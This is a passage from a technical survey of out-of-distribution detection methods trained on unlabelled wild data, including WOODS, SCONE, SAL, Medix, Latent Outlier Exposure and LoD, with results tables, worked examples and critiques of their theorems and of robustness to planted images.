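Most of the improvement comes from having matched outliers at all. Even plain outlier exposure, with nine ID images in the pool for every outlier, lowered the average FPR95 from 72.12% to 18.89%. Adding the constraints lowered it by another seven points, nearly all from Textures and Places365, and reduced accuracy less than plain outlier exposure did. With the mismatched pool at the same π, WOODS did much worse, with an FPR95 of about 54% on the same five test sets.

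The variant in the last row scores images with a small extra network instead of the energy. This network passes the classifier's internal features through one layer of 300 units and outputs a single number. The variant had a clearly lower FPR95 than ordinary WOODS, but its average AUROC was practically the same (97.43% and 97.45%). Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect it to do worse with a mismatched pool, because the energy score already works somewhat before training on the pool, while the extra network starts with no information. They report this in some experiments but give no figures.

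### SCONE: shifted images of known classes

The Huber model assumes that ID images in the pool look like the labelled ones. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, drop this assumption and add a third component for known classes under covariate shift, such as cars in snow:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_shifted + π_s · P_out

Here π_s is the OOD share and π_c is the share of shifted images, which the detector should accept and the classifier should label correctly.

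The argument behind WOODS fails for this pool. In their main experiments, Bai and colleagues use π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1 (one of their table captions swaps the two), so a pool of 10,000 images holds 4,000 ordinary ID images, 5,000 shifted ones and 1,000 outliers. The constraint protects only images like the labelled ones. Rejecting every shifted image lowers the number of accepted images by up to 5,000, five times as much as rejecting every outlier. Rejection also harms the classification of the shifted images, because it pushes all the logits down.

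WOODS constrains labelled images to have energies below zero. SCONE changes only this limit, lowering it to a negative margin η, such as −10. The threshold for pool images stays at zero. If shifted images lie close to labelled ones in the network's feature space, pushing the labelled images' energies far below zero should lower the shifted images' energies too.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Suppose every shifted image is within a distance δ of a labelled image of the same class, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the network correctly classifies every labelled image with an energy below η, and η < −log 2 − Lδ/2, then it also correctly classifies every shifted image. With L = 1 and δ = 4, η must be below −2.69. At η = −3, the two logits of any labelled image differ by at least 4.6. This difference changes by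 at most 4 between the labelled image and the shifted image, so the predicted class stays the same.

The proposition also includes a guarantee that the detector accepts every shifted image, but this guarantee is trivial. The proof sets the two logits to z and −z. Since exp(z) + exp(−z) is never below 2, the energy is never above −0.69, so the detector accepts every possible input, including all outliers. The theory therefore supports the claim about classification but not any claim about detection.

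The experiments show a trade-off between the two. In this one, CIFAR-10 was ID, the shifted images were CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, and the outliers were house numbers:

| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on clean images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, energy score | 75.05% | 94.84% | 35.59% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.61% | 94.68% | 0.84% |
| WOODS (η = 0) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
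| SCONE, η = −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |
| SCONE, η = −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% |

Outlier exposure halved the accuracy on noisy images. SCONE raised it well above that of the original classifier, but its FPR95 was five times that of WOODS. Beyond η = −10, detection got worse and accuracy no longer improved. On LSUN-Crop, a set of scene photographs, SCONE had an FPR95 of 10.23%, compared with 8.26% for a network trained without a pool. A larger test with 100 ImageNet classes showed the same trade-off. SCONE had higher accuracy on noisy images than WOODS (65.34% compared with 44.46%) but also a higher FPR95 (27.13% compared with 10.50%).

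The margin can't fully explain the gain in accuracy. SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was only 76.52% when the pool contained none, and it rose steadily to 86.18% at π_c = 0.9. In the proposition, only the labelled images have to meet the margin, so the margin doesn't explain why noisy images in the pool should help.

Several later papers keep the three-part pool. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reuses SCONE's shares of 0.5 and 0.1. In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li (2024) train a network to learn similar features for altered copies of the same image and for labelled images of the same class, and different features for random pairs. This loss does not treat pool images as outliers, so it does not push the network to reject a noisy image of a cat. Across five outlier data sets, the network's FPR95 was on average 8.34 points lower than SCONE's.

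A deployed system's inputs also change over time. In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SCONE's performance dropped sharply when it moved to a new domain. They add a penalty for sudden changes in the network's confidence from one period to the next. They report that this method has better detection and higher accuracy on corrupted images than SCONE when the data evolves over time, and performs about the same as SCONE on unrelated data sets shown one after another. But their algorithm computes the penalty separately for ID images and shifted images, so someone must first pick the shifted images out of the pool, the kind of sorting SCONE was designed to avoid.

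### WOODS on apple leaves

Nearly all of these results come from standard datasets of small images. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah instead tested WOODS on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes: four diseases and "healthy". The pool held 1,505 unlabeled leaf photographs and 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, which were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, so π was about 0.52. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, so they did not match the outliers in the pool.

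| Method | Outliers in training | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | None | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes/no output per class | None | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | Clean | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% | 93.6% |
| Energy loss | Clean | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra "unknown" class | Clean | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 94.4% |
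| WOODS | Mixed | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% | 91.6% |

WOODS had a lower AUROC than outlier exposure and the energy loss on all three test sets, and on flowers it did worse than a network trained without outliers. But outlier exposure and the energy loss used only the 1,600 ImageNet-O pictures, while the WOODS training pool also included the 1,505 leaves. The study therefore measures how much worse detection gets without a clean pool, but doesn't show which method works best with a mixed one.

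The extra class was almost perfect, perhaps because it learned to recognise anything that isn't a close-up of a leaf. Shah treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it depends on labelled outliers, although outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues' result, a classifier that separates labelled images from pool images should also work with a mixed pool. Shah didn't test such a classifier, though it would have been a natural competitor for WOODS.

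A low OOD share can't explain the weak result, because WOODS did well on CIFAR with only a tenth of the pool OOD. The small, mismatched pool and unstable training are more likely causes. In Shah's first runs, β₁ grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energy of ID images rose from −8 towards zero. Shah attributes this to the pool loss coming to dominate. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a larger β₁ strengthens the constraint on labelled images and should push their energy down. One possible cause is the signs printed in the WOODS paper, which would make the constraint reward high energy on labelled images if w were positive.

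Shah made training stable by cutting the step size for λ from 0.1 to 0.001, raising α from 0.05 to 0.1, and capping β at 5. The smallest step size for λ that Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried was 0.1.

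## Filtering by gradients, with error bounds, from 2024

WOODS trains on the whole pool and relies on a constraint to cancel out the ID images. In 2024, *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* returned to picking out the outliers before training, and added theorems about how many mistakes the filter makes. Its method is called SAL ("Separate And Learn").

SAL scores each image by how strongly it would change a trained classifier. The gradient of the loss for one image has one number for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient is small if the classifier already fits the image well.

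### How SAL selects candidate outliers

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images.
2. Compute the gradient for each labelled image and average them. The average is the reference gradient.
3. Predict a label for each pool image, compute the gradient as if that label were correct, and subtract the reference gradient.
4. Find the direction v along which the pool's gradients lie furthest from the reference. An image's score is the squared length of its gradient's projection onto v.
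5. Choose a threshold that most labelled images (95%, for example) fall below. The pool images above it are the candidate outliers.
6. Train a detector to tell the labelled images from the candidates.

Write g_i for the gradient of pool image i after the subtraction. Then

v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ_i (u · g_i)², and score_i = (v · g_i)²

Here, v is the top singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the g_i. SAL computes gradients only for the penultimate layer's weights, because earlier work found those gradients the most informative for OOD detection. The detector in step 6 is the trained classifier with one extra linear output. SAL fine-tunes it with the ordinary classification loss plus a sigmoid loss.

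Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two features with weights 2 and 0, so the logit for "dog" is twice the first feature. If the predicted label has probability p, the gradient is the feature vector times 1 − p, with a minus sign when the prediction is "dog". Let the reference gradient be (−0.05, 0).

| Pool image | Features | p | Gradient minus reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0.5) | 0.98 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.0001 |
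| Blurry dog | (1, −0.5) | 0.88 | (−0.07, 0.06) | 0.0035 |
| Bicycle | (0.25, 3) | 0.62 | (−0.04, −1.13) | 1.28 |
| Lamp | (−0.25, 2) | 0.62 | (−0.04, 0.76) | 0.57 |
| Wolf | (3, 3) | 0.998 | (0.04, −0.01) | 0.0001 |

The bicycle and the lamp dominate the sum, so v is almost exactly the second axis, (0.007, 1.000). With a threshold of 0.01, SAL selects both. Their gradients point in opposite directions, which is why the score squares the projection.

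SAL misses the wolf because the classifier labels it a dog with such high confidence that the gradient almost vanishes, even though the wolf's second feature is as unusual as the bicycle's. Fukuda and Aizawa's truncated loss has the same weakness. *LoD*, which introduces a later filtering method, criticizes SAL on similar grounds, because a network trained only on labelled images tends to fit outliers as if they were ID. It also notes that SAL's threshold is hard to choose without a clean set of outliers.

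The direction v depends on both the pool and the classifier. It points towards the outliers only if they add more to the sum than the ID images add in some other direction. At π = 0.1 there are nine ID images for every outlier, so the average outlier's squared projection must be roughly nine times as large as an ID image's.

SAL computes a separate reference and a separate v for each predicted class. This seems to matter little, since a single shared v gave an average FPR95 of 1.73% on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.88% with separate ones. Averaging the score over the top six singular vectors instead of using one made detection slightly worse, raising FPR95 from 5.73% to 7.78% with Textures as the outliers.

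### Results on matched pools

The main experiments copy the WOODS set-up, with a matched pool and π = 0.1. These are the FPR95 values for CIFAR-100:

| Training | House numbers | Textures | Places365 | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 1.57% | 27.89% | 60.24% | 18.89% |
| WOODS with a separate head | 0.12% | 9.12% | 29.58% | 7.80% |
| SAL | 0.07% | 5.73% | 3.53% | 1.88% |
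| SAL, GradNorm as the filter score | 1.08% | 50.39% | 62.07% | 23.84% |
| SAL, random labels in step 3 | 39.36% | 54.86% | 77.98% | 57.39% |
| SAL's filter score alone, no detector | 39.75% | 36.38% | 35.94% | 33.58% |

Almost 90% of SAL's lead over WOODS comes from Places365. SAL's classification accuracy was slightly lower, at 73.71% compared with 75.22%.

GradNorm, an older detection score, also uses gradients, but its loss is the divergence between the network's prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes. It takes the length of the whole gradient without projecting it. When GradNorm replaced SAL's filtering score, the results were worse than those of outlier exposure with no filter. Because this replacement changes both the loss and the projection, it doesn't show how much of SAL's success comes from the singular vector.

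The last row shows the effect of the second stage. SAL's score can rank test images directly, but training a detector on the candidates cut the average FPR95 from 33.58% to 1.88%.

This is surprising, because many of the candidates are ID images. With Textures as the outliers at π = 0.1, the filter flagged 3.7% of the pool's ID images and missed 30% of its outliers. In a pool of 10,000, the candidates would include 333 ID images and 700 outliers, so about a third would be ID. On CIFAR-10, an easier classification problem, the error rates were 1.8% and 17%.

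This is partly because training against a mixed set can still work, as Blanchard and colleagues showed, and the filter has raised the OOD share of that set from 0.10 to 0.68. But their argument assumes that the ID images in the mixed set are typical, and the filter selects the ones with the largest gradients. A detector trained on them may learn to reject unusual ID images. This would barely affect FPR95, which is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID images anyway.

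### Unseen and near outliers

SAL's lead over WOODS is smaller when the test outliers come from a different source than the pool's outliers. In one experiment, the labelled images were CIFAR-10, the pool's outliers came from 300K Random Images, and π was 0.1. Over the same five test sets, FPR95 averaged 7.50% for SAL and 9.64% for WOODS, compared with 0.71% and 3.77% when the sources matched. WOODS had a slightly higher average AUROC on the unseen outliers (97.88% compared with 97.47%) and a lower FPR95 on LSUN-Crop.

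In a harder test with Tiny-ImageNet, the pool held cropped pictures and the test set held resized ones, or the other way round. With CIFAR-100 as ID, SAL's FPR95 was 43.11% on the resized pictures and 19.30% on the cropped ones. The better of two earlier methods had 57.52% and 29.48%.

SAL's developers also tested it on near outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 images as the outliers. SAL had an FPR95 of 24.51%, compared with 38.92% for WOODS. When they split CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 unknown classes, the figures were 29.71% and 41.28%. In both experiments the pool contained the same kind of outliers as the test, so the results show that SAL can learn a fine distinction from examples, but not how it would handle near outliers of a kind missing from the pool.

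### What SAL's theorems bound

The main theorem concerns the filter. With probability at least 0.9,

share of ID images flagged ≤ 8βR*/T + sampling error

share of outliers missed ≤ max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M) + sampling error

where Δ = 0.98·η²ζ² − 8βR*. T is the threshold and M the largest score an image could have. R* is the lowest average loss that any choice of weights could reach on ID data, β limits how quickly gradients change as the weights change, and η is a constant between 0 and 1. The discrepancy ζ is a lower limit on the distance between the average ID gradient and the average pool gradient.

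The bound on flagged ID images depends on a low R*. When the loss on an image is small and the loss function is smooth, the gradient must also be small, so ID images have low scores on average. If their average score is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.2, at most 5% of them can exceed the threshold. This part of the theorem adds little in practice, because setting the threshold so that 95% of ID images fall below it already limits the flagged share to about 5%, provided the pool's ID images have scores similar to those of the images used to set it.

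The bound on missed outliers depends on ζ, and its main term vanishes if Δ ≥ π. A sufficient condition is

ζ ≥ 2.011·√(8βR*) + 1.011·√π

ζ itself depends on π. Let D be the distance between the average outlier gradient and the average ID gradient. Because the pool is a mixture, its average gradient differs from the ID average by πD, so ζ can be at most πD. With R* close to zero, the condition requires D to be at least 1.011/√π, which is 1.4 at π = 0.5, 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 4.5 at π = 0.05. Rare outliers therefore have to be more unusual than common ones for the theorem to apply. The condition is also stricter than the filter needs. SAL catches both the bicycle and the lamp, even though their large gradients mostly cancel in the average.

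*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reports that the condition holds by a wide margin on real data. With CIFAR-100, Textures and π = 0.5, the measured ζ was 2.49, compared with 0.71 for the π term. The main term should then be zero, but the filter missed 20% of the outliers. Across the seven values of π tested, it missed 20% to 37%.

The sampling error could account for the gap. For missed outliers, it includes a term of order √(d/n)/π, where d is the number of classifier parameters and n is the number of labelled images. A Wide ResNet of the size used here has roughly 2.2 million parameters, and n was 25,000, so √(d/n) is about 9 even before dividing by π. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for this network unless the omitted constants are tiny.

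The main term also looks too optimistic. The proof shows that outliers have a high average score, then uses Markov's inequality to turn the average into a count. It divides every score by M in this step but appears not to divide the average. A ζ of 2.49 at π = 0.5 implies an average outlier score of at least about 12 (2.49² / 0.5) when R* is negligible. If the average is exactly 12, with M = 20 and T = 1, Markov's inequality guarantees that at least (12 − 1) / (20 − 1), or 58%, of the outliers exceed the threshold, so up to 42% could be missed. If the average is also divided by M, the main term reaches zero only when every outlier has the highest possible score.

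Another theorem covers the detector trained on the candidates. The detector's error exceeds the best achievable error by an amount that grows with the share of missed outliers and with R*·(1 − π)/(πT). The factor (1 − π)/π is the number of ID images per outlier, which is 9 at π = 0.1 and 19 at π = 0.05. It appears because the same false-alarm rate lets in more ID images when they are more common. The proof uses the filter's error bounds, so it has the same two problems.

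Du, who co-developed SAL, later applied the two-stage plan to language models in HaloScope, another chapter of the same thesis. HaloScope estimates which unlabelled model outputs are truthful, then trains a truthfulness classifier on those estimates.

### Medix: a median in place of a singular vector

Medix, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, has much the same first three steps and detector training as SAL, but it picks the candidates differently. It computes the element-wise median of the pool's gradients (the median of each coordinate separately) and removes images until this median is close to the reference gradient.

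The idea came from a small experiment. Abbas and colleagues took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, added house numbers to them in stages, and found that the median moved steadily away from the reference gradient. Removing the right images should therefore bring it back. Checking every possible subset is infeasible, so Medix works greedily:

1. Compute the distance between the median of the remaining gradients and the reference gradient.
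2. For each remaining image, compute how much this distance would drop if that image alone were gone.
3. Move the k images with the largest drops to the candidate outliers.
4. Repeat until the largest remaining drop is below a tolerance ε, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed.

For example, in one coordinate with a reference of 0, five ID images might have the values −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two outliers might have 5 and 6. The mean of the seven is 1.61, while the median is 0.2. Removing either outlier, or the ID image at 0.3, lowers the median to 0.15.

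The median depends only on which side of it each value lies, so an outlier's distance from the median doesn't affect its drop. Medix can still tell images apart because a gradient has thousands of coordinates. An outlier stands out if, in many of these coordinates, it lies on the side towards which the median has shifted. An outlier with an enormous gradient in only a few coordinates doesn't stand out in this way, although SAL would probably find it immediately.

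The stopping rule depends on settings chosen by hand. Abbas and colleagues chose k from 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000, and ε from four values between 0.00005 and 0.05, considering dataset size and aiming for the best detection performance. With k this large, one or two rounds can determine the outcome. In one timing test the pool held about 15,000 images. If half of them were outliers, as in the main experiments, a single round with k = 7,000 would remove nearly as many images as there were outliers. The choice of k can therefore act as a guess at π. Results were fairly stable in the one case they report, where reducing k from 20,000 to 10,000 raised FPR95 on house numbers from 0.16% to 0.68%.

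Filtering those 15,000 images took 75 to 91 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, because every round has to evaluate removing each remaining image.

### Testing the Medix bounds

The theorems describe an ideal filter that knows how many ID images the pool contains. It looks at every subset of that size and keeps the one whose median is closest to the reference gradient. Apart from terms that shrink as the pool grows, the bounds are

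share of ID images flagged ≤ π/(1 − π)

share of outliers kept as ID ≤ (1 − π)/(2π) + separation term

The bound on outliers applies only when π is at most 1/2. For comparison, a filter that kept a random subset of the same size would on average flag a share π of the ID images and keep a share 1 − π of the outliers.

| OOD share π | ID images flagged: bound | Random subset | Outliers kept: bound | Random subset |
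|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, since no share can exceed 1. Both bounds are below 1 only when π is between 1/3 and 1/2, and even then they never guarantee a better result than the random subset. The omitted terms make both bounds looser.

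The bound on flagged ID images follows from counting, not from medians. If a filter keeps exactly as many images as there are ID images and flags the rest, it keeps one outlier for each ID image it flags, so it can't flag more ID images than there are outliers. This holds for any such filter, even one designed to keep every outlier.

The bound on outliers uses the median only weakly. If outliers with similar gradients made up more than half of the kept subset, they would pull its median away from the reference, so the ideal filter would choose another subset. The proof doesn't rule out a share below one half. In the seven-value example, the ideal filter keeps five values. The subset −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 5 and 6 has the same median as the five ID images, 0.1, so the filter could equally well keep both outliers. Such ties should be much rarer with thousands of coordinates, but the proof doesn't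 use this.

The separation term equals 2d·exp(−(Δ − ε)²/(2σ²)), where d is now the number of coordinates in the gradient and σ measures the spread of the outliers' gradients. Δ is the typical gap per coordinate between the average outlier gradient and the reference, and ε is an error tolerance. With d = 2,048, as in one of the Medix experiments, the term falls below 1 only if Δ − ε is more than about 4.1σ.

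These theorems do not cover the greedy procedure that Medix runs. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the procedure with experiments.

### Medix's results and the missing comparison

The main Medix experiments use π = 0.5, five times the share in SAL's experiments. On CIFAR-100 with matched pools, Medix had an average FPR95 of 5.42%, compared with 6.74% for WOODS and 14.26% for outlier exposure. Abbas and colleagues conclude that Medix outperforms all 20 of their baselines.

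Medix uses SAL's second stage, but none of its tables, in the main text or the appendices, include SAL. The SAL paper reports results for CIFAR-100 at π = 0.5, which average 1.40%. On Places365, SAL had 1.27% and Medix 15.99%. The two papers give the same figures, to two decimal places, for outlier exposure, the energy loss and WOODS, so Medix's table compares its results with the same numbers as SAL's table but leaves out SAL's results, which are the best.

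The set-ups may differ slightly. Abbas and colleagues point out that SAL and WOODS mix ID images and outliers in a fixed ratio within each batch, while Medix mixes them across the whole dataset. If this affects the results, it also affects the comparison with WOODS.

Medix did better in some other experiments. With CIFAR-100 as ID, a mismatched pool of 300K Random Images and house numbers as the test outliers, its FPR95 was 41.29%, against 69.41% for WOODS, though their AUROCs were almost equal (87.25% and 86.76%). With a larger network, ResNet-50, its FPR95 on Places365 was 4.13%, against 47.85% for WOODS. On ImageNet-1K, both methods rejected house numbers almost perfectly, but WOODS had a lower FPR95 on Textures (5.43%, against 7.53% for Medix).

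Abbas and colleagues also replaced the median with a simple filter that picks the pool images with the lowest softmax confidence, and kept everything else the same. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 0.16% to 35.43% for house numbers and from 8.02% to 55.54% for Textures. As with GradNorm, these results were worse than those of plain outlier exposure, which uses no filter and had 2.86% and 22.86%.

They attribute Medix's advantage to the quality of its candidates, but their image experiments measure only part of that quality. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as the outliers, they tracked the share of outliers removed but don't report how many ID images Medix removed with them. The element-wise median removed a clearly higher share of the outliers than the geometric median, which is the single point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. The 12.5% error rate they cite comes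 from a simulation with two-dimensional points, where the outliers form a single distant cluster. The paper is also unclear about which error this is, since in one place it is the share of outliers that Medix missed and in another it describes ID points among the candidates.

### Robust statistics and planted images

Both filters adapt ideas from robust statistics, which since the 1960s has studied how to estimate a quantity when some of the data is bad. The median is the classic robust estimate. In the seven-value example, changing the outlier from 6 to 6,000 would push the mean above 850 but leave the median at 0.2. SAL's closest relative is Sever, a 2019 algorithm that uses gradients to find and remove bad training examples. Ilias Diakonikolas worked on both. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* explains that Sever's guarantee applies to the classifier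 obtained after the removal. SAL instead keeps the examples it removes and trains a detector on them.

Robust methods usually need the good data to be in the majority because they have no other way to identify it. SAL avoids this requirement by taking its reference gradient from labelled images, so its filter still found most of the outliers when they made up 90% of the pool. Medix uses the same clean reference, but its bound on outliers holds only until they make up half the pool. Both methods compute the reference as an ordinary mean, so foreign images in the labelled set could shift it.

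Guarantees in robust statistics often hold even when an adversary chooses the bad data. Such a guarantee would be useful for pools collected from a deployed system, because anyone who can send inputs to the system can add images to the pool. Neither SAL nor Medix has one, and neither paper tests its method on a pool with planted images.

SAL's theorems assume that pool images are drawn independently from the Huber mixture. They put few restrictions on the outlier distribution, so they would formally cover an attacker who chose that distribution in advance and then let images be drawn from it at random. But the attacker would also control the discrepancy ζ. Images like the wolf, which the classifier confidently mistakes for a known class, add almost nothing to ζ, and unless ζ is large enough, the theorem gives no bound on missed outliers.

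An attacker could also plant cat images altered so that the classifier is unsure about them and their gradients are large. SAL would select them as candidates, and the detector would learn to reject similar cats. The theorem wouldn't count flagging them as an error, because the Huber model treats anything that doesn't come from the ID distribution as an outlier.

A single planted image can keep SAL from detecting other outliers. If the cat-and-dog classifier has a third feature that it ignores and that is zero for all five pool images, an attacker can plant an image with the features (0, 0, 10). The classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the image's gradient has a length of about 5 and adds 25 to the sum of squares along the third axis. The bicycle and the lamp together add less than 2 along the second. The direction v now follows the planted image's gradient, and the bicycle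 and the lamp both score lower than the blurry dog. In a large pool, the attacker would have to plant gradients that outweigh those of all the real outliers, and do so for every predicted class.

Medix resists this attack because larger gradients get no extra influence. But its bound on outliers doesn't cover attackers. The bound assumes that the outliers' gradients are independent and cluster around a common average far from the reference, and someone who designs the images can violate both assumptions. The bound on flagged ID images holds under any attack because it is based only on counting images, so it would hold even if the filter kept every planted image.

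## Separating outliers by their training loss, 2022 to 2025

SAL and Medix score each pool image with a classifier that has already learned the known classes. The loss during training may also help identify outliers, because networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones. If every pool image gets the label "unknown", that label is correct for the outliers and wrong for the ID images, so the loss may fall sooner for the outliers.

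### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it memorised the wrong labels. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained with random noise in 20% of the labels had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

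Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs of cats, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog". An untrained two-class network gives each photograph a 0.5 probability of being a cat. The correct labels push this probability up with a total gradient of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the wrong ones push it down with 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the network treats all the photographs alike, the two gradients balance at a probability of 0.8, where both equal 16. The loss is then 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a wrong one. To reduce the average loss further, the network has to use details that identify single photographs, such as a particular sofa, which is how it memorises wrong labels.

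Liu, Razavian and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier goes through both phases when it is trained on two Gaussian classes with nearly as many features as examples. Its accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true labels, first rises from about 50% to over 99.99%. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier then fits every wrong label.

Yue and Jha (2022), in *CTRL*, used differences in training loss to find wrong labels. They recorded each training image's loss in every epoch, then used K-means to split the loss curves within each class into a low group and a high group. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the method correctly classified 96% to 97.5% of the labels as right or wrong. Retraining without the images suspected of being mislabeled raised accuracy from about 80% to between 92% and 93%. Yue and Jha mostly tested label error rates of up to 20%,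 and called rates above 50% within a class impractical.

### Latent Outlier Exposure: guessing the labels during training

In anomaly detection, Qiu and colleagues faced a harder problem because they had no labels. Their training data was supposed to be normal but contained hidden anomalies. Their method, Latent Outlier Exposure, estimates which images are anomalous and trains the detector on them as anomalies.

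It needs two losses, L_n for normal images and L_a for anomalies. In the simplest case, L_n is the squared distance between an image's features and a central point, and L_a is one divided by that squared distance. Another version trains a network to recognise how an image was rotated and shifted, and its L_a is the outlier exposure term, which rewards an even spread of probability. With y_i = 1 for a suspected anomaly and 0 otherwise, the total loss is

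Σ_i [ (1 − y_i) · L_n(x_i) + y_i · L_a(x_i) ]

The user sets a contamination ratio α, the assumed share of anomalies. After one or two epochs of treating everything as normal, at least in the image and table experiments, training alternates between two steps on each batch:

1. Compute L_n − L_a for every image, and set y_i = 1 for the share α with the highest values.
2. Keep these labels fixed and update the network once.

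Changing y_i from 0 to 1 changes the total by L_a − L_n, so the rule in step 1 gives the lowest total for the required number of anomalies. For example, labelling an image at a squared distance of 0.25 from the centre as an anomaly raises the total by 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, while labelling one at a squared distance of 2 lowers it by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the second image is the better candidate.

A "soft" version allows for wrong guesses by training on the average of the two losses for each suspected outlier. Both versions score test images with L_n alone, because anomalies at test time may differ from those in the training data.

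The table shows the AUROC for one of the detectors that Qiu and colleagues tried. The image sets had 10% anomalies, and the method was given the true ratio. The video task was to find unusual events on a pedestrian walkway.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Video, 10% | Video, 20% | Video, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everything as normal | 91.3% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 76.0% | 66.6% |
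| Drop the suspects | 93.5% | 89.1% | 82.7% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Latent Outlier Exposure, hard | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| Latent Outlier Exposure, soft | 94.9% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 71.5% |

On the image sets, learning from the suspected anomalies worked better than discarding them, and on CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.8 points below training on clean data. On video, the hard version did worse than ignoring the anomalies. One possible reason is that the video experiments also retrained the feature extractor, which was frozen in the image experiments. Wrong guesses could then change the features and lead to more wrong guesses.

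On some of the 30 tabular datasets, the method did better when trained on contaminated data than the same detector did when trained on clean data. But Qiu and colleagues made the contaminating anomalies by adding noise to anomalies from the test set. They added a lot of noise to limit how much test information leaked into training, but the detector may still have learned some of it.

### What a wrong contamination ratio does

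Suppose a batch of 500 images contains 50 anomalies, a true ratio of 10%. If α is 15%, the method must flag 75 images, so it treats at least 25 normal images as anomalies. If α is 5%, it flags only 25 and treats at least 25 anomalies as normal.

On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points in α lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4 points. Both the hard and soft versions always did better than treating everything as normal. The soft version also did better than dropping the suspected outliers when α was off by up to 15 percentage points.

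Small batches cause similar mistakes even when α is correct. The rotation detector used batches of ten, so with α = 10% the method marks one image per batch as a suspected anomaly. If the anomalies are spread at random, about 35% of batches contain none (0.9¹⁰), and the image marked in those batches is normal. This detector gained less on CIFAR-10, from 84.0% to 86.4%, compared with 88.2% on clean data.

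### LoD: the whole pool as one extra class

A detector trained on wild data has a labelled ID set, which anomaly detection lacks. *LoD* ("Loss-difference OOD Detection"), by Geng, Li and colleagues, uses this set to avoid guessing the ratio. They criticize earlier methods for two problems, which they call model bias and the threshold dilemma.

Model bias means that labelled ID images dominate training, so the network tends to fit outliers as known classes. For example, SAL's classifier classified the wolf as a dog. The criticism applies more to SAL than to WOODS, because WOODS trains on the pool as well as the labelled images.

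The threshold dilemma is that, without a clean set of outliers, nobody can check how many outliers a threshold such as SAL's misses.

LoD works as follows:

1. Label every pool image as class K + 1, "unknown".
2. Train a classifier with K + 1 outputs on the labelled images and the pool for 100 epochs. Each batch of 128 holds 96 labelled images and 32 pool images.
3. Record the loss −log p_{K+1} of each pool image throughout training, and take its mean.
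4. Split these means into two groups with K-means. The low-loss group becomes the candidate outliers.
5. Train a detector on the labelled images and the candidates, much as SAL does.

A wolf in the pool is now labelled "unknown", and no wolf is labelled "dog", so the network can learn to tell wolves from dogs. A dog in the pool is also labelled "unknown", which contradicts the labelled dogs, so its loss should stay high.

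*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) had already recommended averaging the loss over training, because the loss on a single image fluctuates between epochs. It also advised comparing only images with the same label, which LoD does automatically because the whole pool has one label.

K-means also uses a threshold, but computes it from the data as the midpoint between the means of the two groups. When outliers are rare and the losses of ID images vary widely, this threshold can put many ID images among the outlier candidates. Suppose one outlier has a mean loss of 0.4, and nine ID images have mean losses of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. K-means sets the threshold at 2.14, so four of the five candidates below it are ID images. K-means also returns two groups when the pool has no outliers. Geng and colleagues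 report how well the final detector works, but not how many ID images get through the filter.

### How many labels are wrong

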